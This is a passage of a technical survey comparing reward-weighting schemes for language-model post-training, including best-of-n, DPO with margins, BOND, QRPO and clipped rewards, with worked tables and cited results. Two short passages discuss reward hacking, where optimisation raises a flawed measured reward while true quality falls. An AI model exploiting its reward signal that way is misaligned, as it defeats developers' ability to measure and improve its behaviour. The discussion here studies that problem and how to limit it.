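Within a group, exponential weighting gives the winner exp(gap/β) times the weight of the runner-up. For the gap of 0.1 in the example, this factor is 1.1 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the top response gets all the group's weight, and exact ties split it equally. Winner-only training is therefore the extreme case in which any difference in score outweighs any amount of divergence. This equivalence holds only within each group. Averaged over many groups, winner-only training still targets the best-of-n distribution, whereas π* approaches a policy that always gives the best possible response as β approaches zero.

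Small values of β also produce very large weights, so Peng and colleagues cap them. The cap proved important when He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Direct Advantage Regression*. They trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on scores from a larger Qwen2 model, and GPT-4-Turbo compared its responses with those of the model before training. On helpfulness, weighted regression won 92.7% of comparisons, against 88.3% for fine-tuning on best-of-n samples. On harmlessness, it won 85.8%, against 84.4%. On summarisation, both methods won about 98%, but the weighted method's summaries averaged 250 characters and the best-of-n model's averaged 409. Weighted regression also worked well with a single response per prompt, which would give best-of-n nothing to choose from.

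This is weak evidence that reward size itself helps. The weighted method also penalized moving away from the original model, which the best-of-n baseline did not. In their tuning experiments, He and colleagues also got the best results with settings that removed most of the size information. They rescaled advantages to a standard deviation of 1, used a total penalty of 0.05 in place of β, and capped the weights at 20. Leaving aside a correction for divergence, a response 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches that cap, and one 0.15 below average gets a weight under 0.05. In effect, training imitated nearly all the above-average responses equally. The results are therefore better evidence for keeping several good responses than for using their exact scores.

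### Spending divergence where it matters

The strongest theoretical reason to use reward size is that it produces larger updates on prompts whose rewards vary more. Suppose the rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Weighting that distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/(2β²) nats. At β = 1, this is 0.005 nats if σ is 0.1 and 0.5 nats if σ is 1.

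Best-of-4 can spend 0.64 nats on either prompt, and its winner scores 1.03σ above average. These are the results for a pair of prompts, one with σ = 0.1 and the other with σ = 1:

| Method | Nats spent, σ = 0.1 | Reward gained, σ = 0.1 | Nats spent, σ = 1 | Reward gained, σ = 1 | Total nats | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
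| Exponential, β = 0.63 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 1.60 |

For the same total divergence, exponential weighting gains about 40% more reward than best-of-4. Most of the advantage comes from moving divergence away from the prompt where it adds almost no reward. With 0.64 nats on the σ = 1 prompt, exponential weighting would gain 1.13, not much more than the 1.03 from best-of-4. The win-rate theorem in favour of best-of-n doesn't address this, because it counts a win on either prompt equally.

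The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all prompts share one divergence budget. Prompts do share the parameters of a single network, though, so improving the model on one can make it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out examples during a run of DPO on preference pairs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had improved some examples at the expense of others, without any information about which mattered more.

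Dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation loses this advantage, because exponential weighting then makes updates of the same size for every prompt. *MeanFlowAdvantage* (Tang, Xie and Lin, 2026), which presents a method for image generators, avoids this by subtracting each prompt's mean but dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts. This puts the scores on a convenient scale while preserving the differences in spread between prompts.

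### What rankings leave out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can solve this allocation problem in general from rankings alone. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts, a medical question and a request for a poem. One model gives the better medical answer and the other the better poem. Two developers agree about which responses are better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their rankings are identical no matter how many comparisons they collect, so any algorithm that uses only rankings must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

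The proof assumes that training cannot produce a model that is best on both prompts. Without that limit, rankings would be enough. The theorem applies to winner-only training even when the evaluator gives numerical scores, because selection uses only their order.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how much reward a model can lose by learning only from rankings. They treat a pre-trained model as a fixed set of m strategies for answering, and further training as learning which strategy to use on which query. The model can't distinguish every query from every other, so it has to make one choice for many queries. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for any model and any algorithm that learns from rankings, there are true rewards for which the best achievable policy earns at least on the order of √m times as much as the trained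 one. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict the loss on a typical task.

A small version of one of their examples shows the mechanism. Three strategies earn these rewards on three queries that the model can't tell apart:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

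Strategy C has the highest average reward, but it never has the highest reward in a group. If each group contains one response from each strategy, winner-only training learns to use A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. The resulting average reward is 0.56, which is worse than the 0.59 from choosing among the three at random. A policy gradient on the same rewards would move towards C.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to recheck its work, is a real example of strategy C because it is often unnecessary on a given problem but helps over many. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human annotator to compare pairs of correct responses to 50 reasoning questions. It preferred the response without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. They didn't train a model on those preferences, so the experiment shows that the labels would discourage backtracking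 but not how much this would reduce accuracy. A checker that scores only the final answer would have given both responses in each pair the same reward.

### Preference losses that use the margin

Many developers train on pairs of responses with a label for the better one. DPO, short for "direct preference optimization", turns the formula for π* into a loss for such pairs:

1. Rearranging the formula expresses a response's reward as β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant for the prompt. The part without the constant is the policy's *implicit reward*.
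2. Subtracting the implicit reward of the losing response from that of the winning one gives the implicit gap, m. The constant cancels.
3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the winner beats the loser is σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is the logistic function. DPO minimises −ln σ(m).

The resulting update raises the winner's log-likelihood and lowers the loser's, with a weight proportional to σ(−m). Before training, m is zero and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, whether the scores were 2.0 and 1.9 or 2.0 and 0.0. The weight shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so DPO has no finite target for the gap. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that if every response appears in only one pair, the loss reaches its minimum only as all the gaps go to infinity, for any β. Some policies that reach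 this minimum give the winning responses almost no probability and put nearly all of it on responses absent from the data.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) changes the loss to −ln σ(m − Δ), where the offset Δ grows with the difference between the two scores. The weight becomes σ(Δ − m), so a pair with a larger score difference gets a larger weight, which stays large until the policy's margin m is also larger. In the main experiments, Δ = ln d, where d is the score difference, so the initial weight is d/(1 + d).

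Fisch and colleagues' method, reward-model distillation, instead uses a squared error, (m − d)², where d is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. The update is proportional to d − m, so it stops when the implicit gap m equals the score difference and reverses if the policy overshoots. The loss doesn't need a label for which response won. Given sufficiently varied data, it has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective. The loss's target depends on the scores, unlike the target in BoNBoN's squared error.

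The three losses treat a narrow pair (d = 0.1) and a wide pair (d = 2) as follows:

| Loss | Initial push, narrow pair | Initial push, wide pair | Implicit gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| DPO with an offset | 0.09 | 0.67 | None |
| Reward-model distillation | 0.20 | 4.00 | The score difference |

The numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each loss has its own scale.

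Amini and colleagues tested the offset on three tasks. For positive movie reviews, they trained GPT2-Large with various KL penalties and compared the models on sentiment and divergence. Models trained with the offset made up all of those with the best combinations of the two at 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% at 7,500. In a test on toxic prompts with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset cut toxicity almost by half while plain DPO barely reduced it, though the gap narrowed with 10,000. The results were less clear for summarisation, where the offset came from human ratings on a seven-point scale. Its win rate against plain DPO was between 48% and 62% at five sampling temperatures, with only 100 test prompts. Taking the logarithm of the score difference worked better than using the raw difference on movie reviews. The logarithm gave a sentiment reward of about 0.8 at 0.4 nats of divergence,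 whereas the raw difference reached it at about 1 nat.

Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performs about as well as DPO when the preference data is unbiased and significantly better when it is biased. The improvement was largest in a version that trains against several reward models to guard against the errors of any single one.

### Asking people how much better a response is

If a reward model learned its scores from rankings, a margin-aware loss may only recover what the rankings already implied. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected the sizes of preferences directly, by showing annotators more than 25,000 pairs of responses and asking how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. This took annotators about 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. Whitfill and Slocum then trained models with the same squared-error loss as in distillation, using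 the stated amounts as the targets.

In the most direct test, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. The method with payment data picked the model that the annotator preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The advantage was larger in a simulation with known rewards, where the method's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, but it received exact reward differences while DPO received only the winners.

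Training on the real payment data had smaller effects. On held-out pairs, the new method and DPO each chose the preferred response about 51% of the time. When each pair was weighted by what people would pay, the new method scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, scoring 66.7% to the new method's 55.6%. These results fit the stakes argument, since the new method got no more pairs right than DPO, but the pairs it got right mattered more. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the new method's win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for DPO.

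### Adaptive margins that point in opposite directions

Later methods adjust the target gap for each pair or dataset. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *ξ-DPO* why a single fixed target is risky. They trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO, a variant of DPO that adds the same target margin, γ, to every pair. On data with small reward gaps, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On data with large gaps, the same change made almost no difference (31.5% and 30.2%). Forcing similar responses far apart can evidently do great damage. Their own method measures the gap as a ratio between −1 and 1, and sets the target before training from the range of gaps in the dataset.

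*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets larger target margins for clear pairs and smaller ones for ambiguous pairs, on the grounds that a small reward gap often means an unreliable label. It reports an average improvement of 4.4% over other methods on standard chat benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1% to 39.0%, but the uncorrected rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. The gaps are computed from the policy's own implicit rewards, so a "clear" pair is one the model already separates well, which isn't necessarily one where the choice matters.

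*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) does the reverse, strengthening the training signal for pairs with small reward gaps and weakening it for pairs with large ones. A reward model estimates the gaps. Rho argues that DPO overfits to obvious preferences and learns too little from subtle ones. On a summarisation task with a 7B model, the method beat its closest competitor by about 5 percentage points at ordinary sampling temperatures and by 11.3 points at a high one. Most of the gain came from strengthening the signal for small-gap pairs.

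Sun's results fit the stakes argument and Rho's count against it, at least as a practical guide. The two studies used different data, baselines and sources for the reward gaps, so they don't show which direction is better. They suggest that beating plain DPO, which gives all pairs equal weight at the start of training, is weak evidence for any particular use of the margin.

### When score sizes mean something

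The stakes argument requires one-point differences in reward to be comparable across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences between models only if one equals the other times a positive constant, plus an amount that may vary from prompt to prompt. An evaluator that adds three points to every response on one prompt therefore does no harm, and mean-centring removes them anyway, but one that doubles the differences on a prompt also doubles that prompt's apparent stakes. Standard-deviation normalisation multiplies each prompt's differences by a separate constant, so it can change which model counts as best.

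Pass rates meet the stricter requirement when the goal is to maximize the number of correct answers, because raising the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points adds the same expected number of correct answers on any prompt. The fraction of unit tests that a program passes is harder to interpret, because a program that passes nine tests out of ten may still be useless.

Ratings work if the designer has calibrated them so that an extra point means the same improvement wherever it occurs. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary five-point scales do this and prefer money, because five dollars is worth five times as much as one. But their annotators only stated amounts and did not actually pay them. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which assumes that annotators care equally strongly on average.

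Bradley–Terry scores also have a unit, because a difference in score is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. A difference of 0.1 means people choose the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time, and a difference of 2 means they choose it 88% of the time. This measures how consistently people agree, which can be very different from how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns similar differences to both pairs. Whitfill and Slocum found that training on payment data predicted what people would pay with 56% lower squared error than training on rankings through Bradley–Terry.

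Zhao and colleagues add that developers have to know how disagreement relates to reward before they can infer reward from disagreement. Suppose people choose each response with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of to the exponential of its reward. Rewards of 2 and 1 then produce the same choice probabilities as rewards of 200 and 100, so even unlimited comparisons can't show how large the difference in reward is.

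Scores from an AI judge can be useful even though one point may not always represent the same difference in quality. He et al. asked ten models either to score responses separately or to compare them directly, and checked the results against human preferences. Separate scores agreed with people more often in every test they reported. For GPT-4 judging harmlessness, the agreement was 79% with scores and 56% with direct comparisons. This supports using the scores to rank responses, but it doesn't show that a two-point gap represents twice the difference in quality of a one-point gap. This matters more with exponential weighting, which can turn a modest error in the scale into a large error in the weights.

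Developers can also collect a little information about size without scoring everything. For example, annotators for Meta's Llama 2 marked whether the preferred response was significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding a few numerical judgments keeps the loss from using rankings within a constant factor. The number of judgments grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

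## Rank-based and bounded weights as a middle position

A developer who distrusts the size of the scores can still train on every response in a group, including the losing ones. To limit how much any one score counts, the developer can replace scores with ranks or flatten the top of the scale.

Suppose the winner in the running example had scored 10 instead of 2.0, perhaps because of an error in the reward model. The mean-centred advantages would change from 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and −1.1 to 6.9, −1.2, −2.6 and −3.1, so training would now make the runner-up less likely. Standard-deviation normalisation limits the outlier's effect, because no weight in a group of N can exceed √(N−1), or 1.73 here, but the runner-up's weight would still fall from 0.92 to −0.30. A rule based on ranks would give the same weights as before.

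### How BOND combines imitation with a policy gradient

BOND moves the policy π towards the best-of-n distribution πₙ by minimising

(1 − λ) KL(πₙ ‖ π) + λ KL(π ‖ πₙ),

a weighted sum known as a Jeffreys divergence, with λ between 0 and 1. The first term, the *forward KL*, is large when the policy rarely produces something that πₙ makes likely. Minimising it alone, by fine-tuning on winners, can leave the policy spread too widely. The second term, the *backward KL*, is large when the policy often produces something that πₙ makes rare. Minimising it alone can narrow the policy to very few responses.

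To reduce the backward KL, Sessa and colleagues use a policy gradient:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, and k more from the reference model π₀.
2. Estimate the quantile F(y) of each policy response y as the share of the k reference responses that score no higher.
3. Take a REINFORCE step with ln F(y) as the reward, minus a penalty of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]/(n − 1). The baseline is the average for the other responses in the batch.

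In the running example the quantiles are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Their logarithms, after mean-centring, give weights of 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79. The two parts of BOND treat the runner-up differently. If the four responses are the only possible ones, each with its own logit, the first step with n = 4 moves the logits in these proportions:

| Objective | Score 2.0 | Score 1.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.0 |
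|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL only | +0.43 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Backward KL only | +0.44 | +0.23 | −0.08 | −0.60 |
| Equal mix | +0.44 | +0.12 | −0.13 | −0.42 |

Sessa and colleagues compared these three objectives on XSum, a news summarisation task, using T5, an older Google language model. Their reward model checked whether the article supported the summary. They estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt and set n to 4, 8 and 16. Only the equal mix kept both divergences low. It also raised the average log quantile about as much as the backward KL did. The forward KL raised it less, which fits Gui and colleagues' finding that plain training on winners barely approached its target.

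### From BOND to Gemma

Generating 16 reference responses for every prompt takes too much compute for large models. The practical version, J-BOND, uses one response from the policy and two from an *anchor*, a running average of the policy's recent weights. It trains the policy to imitate the better anchor response. The policy's own response gets a reward of −ln 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.

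Sessa and colleagues chose this penalty so that a median response's average reward equals its log quantile. Such a response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is a quarter of −ln 16, or ln 0.5. The average reward is also close to the log quantile at the 10th percentile, at −2.25 compared with −2.30. At the 1st percentile the figures are −2.72 and −4.61, because J-BOND limits the penalty for a terrible response and the log quantile does not.

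On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, J-BOND gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. The best J-BOND checkpoint scored 54.2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against 45.4 for the best REINFORCE checkpoint. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 31.2 and 26.6. The gains on two other benchmarks were about one point. Gemini also compared both models' chat responses with those of three Mistral models, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and J-BOND's average was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than REINFORCE's. These results don't isolate the effect of using ranks, because J-BOND, unlike REINFORCE, also imitated winners and used a moving anchor.

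Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward resists reward hacking better than standard methods do, because it discourages bad responses more than it encourages excellent ones and depends only on rank. They didn't test this directly, and their reward curves come from the same reward model that guided training. The conjecture is plausible for an outlier score of 10, which gets no more weight than a 2.0 would at the same rank. But a bad response that the reward model ranks first still gets the largest weight.

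Google continued to use the method for at least one more generation. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists "improved versions of BOND" in the reinforcement learning stage, along with two methods that average the weights of several models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach to post-training and adds a thinking mode, but it doesn't mention BOND, so it is unclear whether Gemma 4 used it.

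### A separate target for every response

Quantiles also make it possible to calculate Z, the normalising constant in the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, which DPO can only cancel out. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, do this by using the quantile as the reward. If scores are continuous, the quantile of a response drawn from π₀ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model. It follows that

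Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

Their method, QRPO, then minimises a squared error for each response separately:

(F(y) − β ln Z − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)])².

At β = 0.1, the loss reaches zero when the best possible response is 10 times as likely as before and the median response has 7% of its original probability. Even an extreme score cannot raise the target above that factor. By contrast, if raw rewards followed a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate of Z at this β would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

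QRPO's target has the same form as the policy that Gui and colleagues proved has the highest win rate for its divergence. Best-of-n comes close to that policy, and Matrenok and colleagues match the two by setting n = 1/β + 1. In their preliminary experiments, replacing F with ln F, the reward in BOND, gave slightly worse results.

The QRPO paper compares 225 models trained with each of four methods, QRPO, DPO, SimPO and REBEL. REBEL fits the gap in implicit reward between two responses to their difference in score. QRPO had the highest length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in three of four combinations of model and dataset, and tied with DPO and SimPO in the fourth. It beat REBEL, the only method that used raw score differences, by 4 to 10 percentage points. This is suggestive evidence that ranks work better than raw scores, although REBEL also differs from QRPO in needing pairs of responses.

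On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered the rate to 18.8%.

QRPO's ranks were often very coarse. For one of the two chat datasets, the researchers used a single reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile was either 0 or 1. For the other they used three, which allowed four values. More reference responses helped when the model trained on its own samples with a stronger KL penalty.

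Matrenok and colleagues also found that longer responses had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. They suggest that their reward model corrects for length and that converting its scores to preferences loses the correction. But the QRPO model in that comparison had also learned from a yes-or-no comparison with one reference response, so the conversion can't be the whole explanation.

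### Softer selection and capped rewards

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a version of best-of-n that draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives an ordinary sample. As n grows, the result approaches the best KL-penalised policy, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Convergence is slow when β is small. With n = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theoretical upper bound on the divergence is below 0.003 nats at β = 1 but about 4 nats at β = 0.1. The finite sample also limits the effect of extreme rewards, because the method can only pick a response that was drawn. Even an enormous score can't make a response more than n times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling.

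Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of selection with flawed rewards. They sampled 60,000 responses to one prompt and made true reward fall as measured reward rose among the highest scorers. When this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. With small reward models trained on noisy preferences, true reward declined at large n. Tuning the temperature prevented this decline, but so did choosing a smaller n, and the tuning algorithm needs some true-reward scores. Khalaf and colleagues didn't train a policy on the selected responses.

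Developers can also keep the scores but limit their upper end. Clipping replaces every score above a cap with the cap. A log-sigmoid reward, ln σ(r − c), compares the score r with a reference score c. It levels off at zero for scores far above c, but keeps falling almost in a straight line for scores far below it. This table gives each rule's weights for the running example, and its weights if the winner had scored 10:

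| Rule | Weights in the example | Weights if the winner scored 10 | What it still discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 selection | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Same | All differences within the kept pair and within the rejected pair |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 1 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.10, 0.06 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | The other responses, when one score is extreme |
| Quantile reward, β = 1/3 | 0.56, 0.26, 0.12, 0.06 | Same | The size of every gap |
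| Log quantile, mean-centred | 0.59, 0.30, −0.10, −0.79 | Same | The size of every gap |
| Clipping at 1.5, mean-centred | 0.63, 0.63, −0.38, −0.88 | Same | Differences above the cap |
| Log-sigmoid with c = 1.1, mean-centred | 0.44, 0.41, −0.25, −0.60 | 0.70, 0.33, −0.34, −0.69 | Most of the difference between high scores |

The soft best-of-n and quantile rows are shares of the total weight, while the last three rows include negative weights.

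The rank-based rules limit the effect of the extreme score, but they also exaggerate the gap of 0.1 at the top. The quantile reward gives the winner about twice the runner-up's share, while the log-sigmoid reward gives them almost equal shares. Ranks also hide how much a prompt matters. If every score were a tenth as large, the rank-based weights would stay the same, but clipping would give much smaller ones. Clipping and log-sigmoid rewards keep this information but depend on the scale of the scores, so a developer has to choose a sensible cap or reference score for each reward model.

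### Filtering out poor samples and grading the rest

Weighting rules combine two decisions that a designer can make separately: whether to drop poor samples, and whether to give better samples more weight among those that remain. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, tested all four combinations on simulated robots. Their method learns corrections to a fixed policy that imitates recorded actions. It either keeps all candidate actions or drops those with no estimated advantage over the fixed policy's action. It then weights the remaining actions equally or by exp(A/T), where A is the normalised advantage and the temperature T plays the role of β. Higher scores are better:

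| Samples | Weights | Hopping robot | Running robot | Hand turning a pen | Robot in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | Equal | 99.0 | 87.8 | 56.4 | 45.0 |
| Keep all | T = 1 | 101.5 | 88.6 | 56.3 | 65.0 |
| Keep all | T = 0.3 | 94.9 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 71.0 |
| Keep all | T = 0.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 56.9 | 48.3 |
| Drop poor | Equal | 98.6 | 93.3 | 64.8 | 32.5 |
| Drop poor | T = 1 | 101.9 | 96.1 | 65.5 | 40.0 |
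| Drop poor | T = 0.3 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Drop poor | T = 0.1 | 90.9 | 96.0 | 72.1 | 17.5 |

Filtering helped the running robot and hurt the maze robot under every weighting. Zhao, Pan and colleagues explain that the maze robot has to join pieces of different routes, and that low-advantage actions often connect them. This explanation may not apply to language models whose evaluator scores each response as a whole, because training doesn't have to join pieces of different responses.

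Mild grading, at T = 1, was safer than sharp grading. It matched or beat equal weights on three of the four tasks and fell 0.1 short on the other. Sharp grading, at T = 0.1, lowered the hopping robot's score by 8 to 10 points. The researchers conclude that graded weights consistently beat equal ones, but their results support this only when the temperature is well chosen.

Filtering can matter more when much of the data is poor. *WARP-RM* (2026) scores short stretches of robot demonstrations by the progress they make. A policy trained on 97% of the stretches succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, while one trained on the best 34% succeeded in 19.

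Kim, Kirjonen and Hämäläinen (2022), in *Learning High-Risk High-Precision Motion Control*, combined filtering with gentler weighting for simulated billiards, where an error of a degree or two can ruin a shot. They modified advantage-weighted regression to keep only shots that beat the predicted reward for their position, and weighted each by its advantage instead of the exponential of its advantage. With the group mean as the prediction, this rule would give the running example weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0. If the winner had scored 10, the weights would be 6.9, 0, 0 and 0, because the rule doesn't cap the influence of an extreme score.

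The change improved the average reward and removed the need to choose β. Kim and colleagues introduced the filter and the new weights together, so we can't tell which one helped. Successful shots also differed in weight mainly because of the positions they were taken from. Potting the ball earned about 1 and missing earned close to 0, so a successful shot's weight was roughly 1 minus the predicted reward. The weight was about 0.9 from a position where one shot in ten succeeds, and about 0.1 where nine in ten do.

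A weight that rises in a straight line above a cut-off also has a theoretical basis. Dai and Du show that replacing the KL divergence with certain other divergences turns the exponential weight into a power of a linear function, with zero weight below a cut-off. The simplest case penalises the squared relative change in each response's probability, and the power is then 1, which gives the straight line. With β = 1 and half that squared change as the penalty, the four responses get shares of 0.47, 0.44, 0.09 and 0. These are close to the exponential shares, except that the worst response gets nothing.

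## Whether the discarded losing samples carried useful information

With pass/fail rewards and fresh samples, leaving out the failing responses does not change the average first training step. If passing responses have weight 1 and failing ones have weight 0, the average step follows the gradient of the pass rate p, as it does under REINFORCE with any constant baseline. Training on only the failures, with weight −1, gives the same average step, because lowering the probability of failing, 1 − p, is the same as raising p.

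Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with its own logit. A and B are right and have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, while C is wrong and has probability 0.4. A single sample changes the logits in these proportions:

| Sampled response | Weight | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| B (right) | +1 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
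| C (wrong) | −1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Training on passes makes the first change 40% of the time, the second 20% of the time and no change otherwise, which averages +0.16, +0.08 and −0.24. Training on failures makes the third change 40% of the time, which gives exactly the same average. So if failures help in practice, it must be because they reduce the noise around that average, because real training reuses samples after the policy has changed, or because someone uses more information about the failures than the fact that they failed.

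Averaging over each prompt's passing responses follows the gradient of log p in large groups, where p is the chance that a response passes. In small groups it favours hard prompts much less, because a group without a pass gives no update. A theorem in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* implies that with N samples the average step is the gradient of p times [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p. At p = 0.01 this factor is 3.9 with four samples and 47 with 64, compared with 100 in the limit. Davis and Recht note in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that a developer could follow the gradient of log p exactly by sampling until a fixed number of responses pass, though at p = 0.01 each pass would take about 100 attempts.

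The practical version of the maximum-likelihood method uses failed responses. It subtracts 1/N from every response's weight to reduce noise, and skips groups where every response fails. It matched or beat GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE on every model and task in the paper, and in the best case was 20 times as efficient as GRPO in its use of test-time attempts. GRPO also trains on failures, so this gain is better evidence for giving hard prompts more weight than for using the losing samples.

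### Noise around the average step

Subtracting the mean reward doesn't always make the steps less noisy. *ABC* (2026) gives a counterexample with one right answer, one wrong answer and a single parameter, the logit of the right answer. The table shows the variance of the step from one sample, and the middle row extends the calculation to failures alone.

| Training signal | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
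|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.0009 |
| Failures only | 0.0009 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| Both, after subtracting p | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |

All three methods have the same average step in each column, 0.09 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Subtracting the mean slightly reduces the variance on the hard prompt (p = 0.1) but makes it 64 times as large on the easy one (p = 0.9). On the easy prompt, passes-only training takes a step of 0.1 nine times out of ten and no step otherwise. With the mean subtracted, the step is 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the one time in ten that the answer is wrong. In this model, subtracting the mean increases the variance whenever p is above two-thirds.

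The result depends on there being only one right answer. If the 0.9 is split equally between two right answers, and the variance is summed over separate logits for all three answers, passes-only training has a variance of 0.45, and subtracting the mean cuts it to 0.09. The extra noise comes from moving probability back and forth between the two right answers, which doesn't change the pass rate. A language model can usually write a correct solution in a huge number of ways, so this version is closer to real training. It also fits the experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, where subtracting the baseline generally reduced the variance, especially with few samples per prompt.

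This noise can also reduce the variety of responses. If every response to a prompt passes, the average step is zero under all three methods. Mean-centred and failures-only training then make no updates, but passes-only training keeps making whichever correct response it samples more likely to be sampled again. Over many steps, other correct responses can disappear by chance.

### Winner-only training against policy gradients

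Xiong and colleagues compared the methods over full training runs on math problems. In each iteration, they drew four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and −1 otherwise. They tuned each algorithm separately and averaged accuracy over the benchmarks Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench.

| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
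|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | Not reported |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without the groups in which all four responses pass or all four fail. The best methods that use failures beat RAFT++ by only 0.3 points on Qwen and 0.9 on Llama, and RAFT++ beat plain REINFORCE on both models. Correcting for stale samples made more difference. Adding the probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, which makes it RAFT++, gained 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. The gain required clipping, since RAFT with the ratio alone did worse than plain RAFT.

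RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and its progress slowed once entropy was low, presumably because the policy had stopped trying different lines of reasoning.

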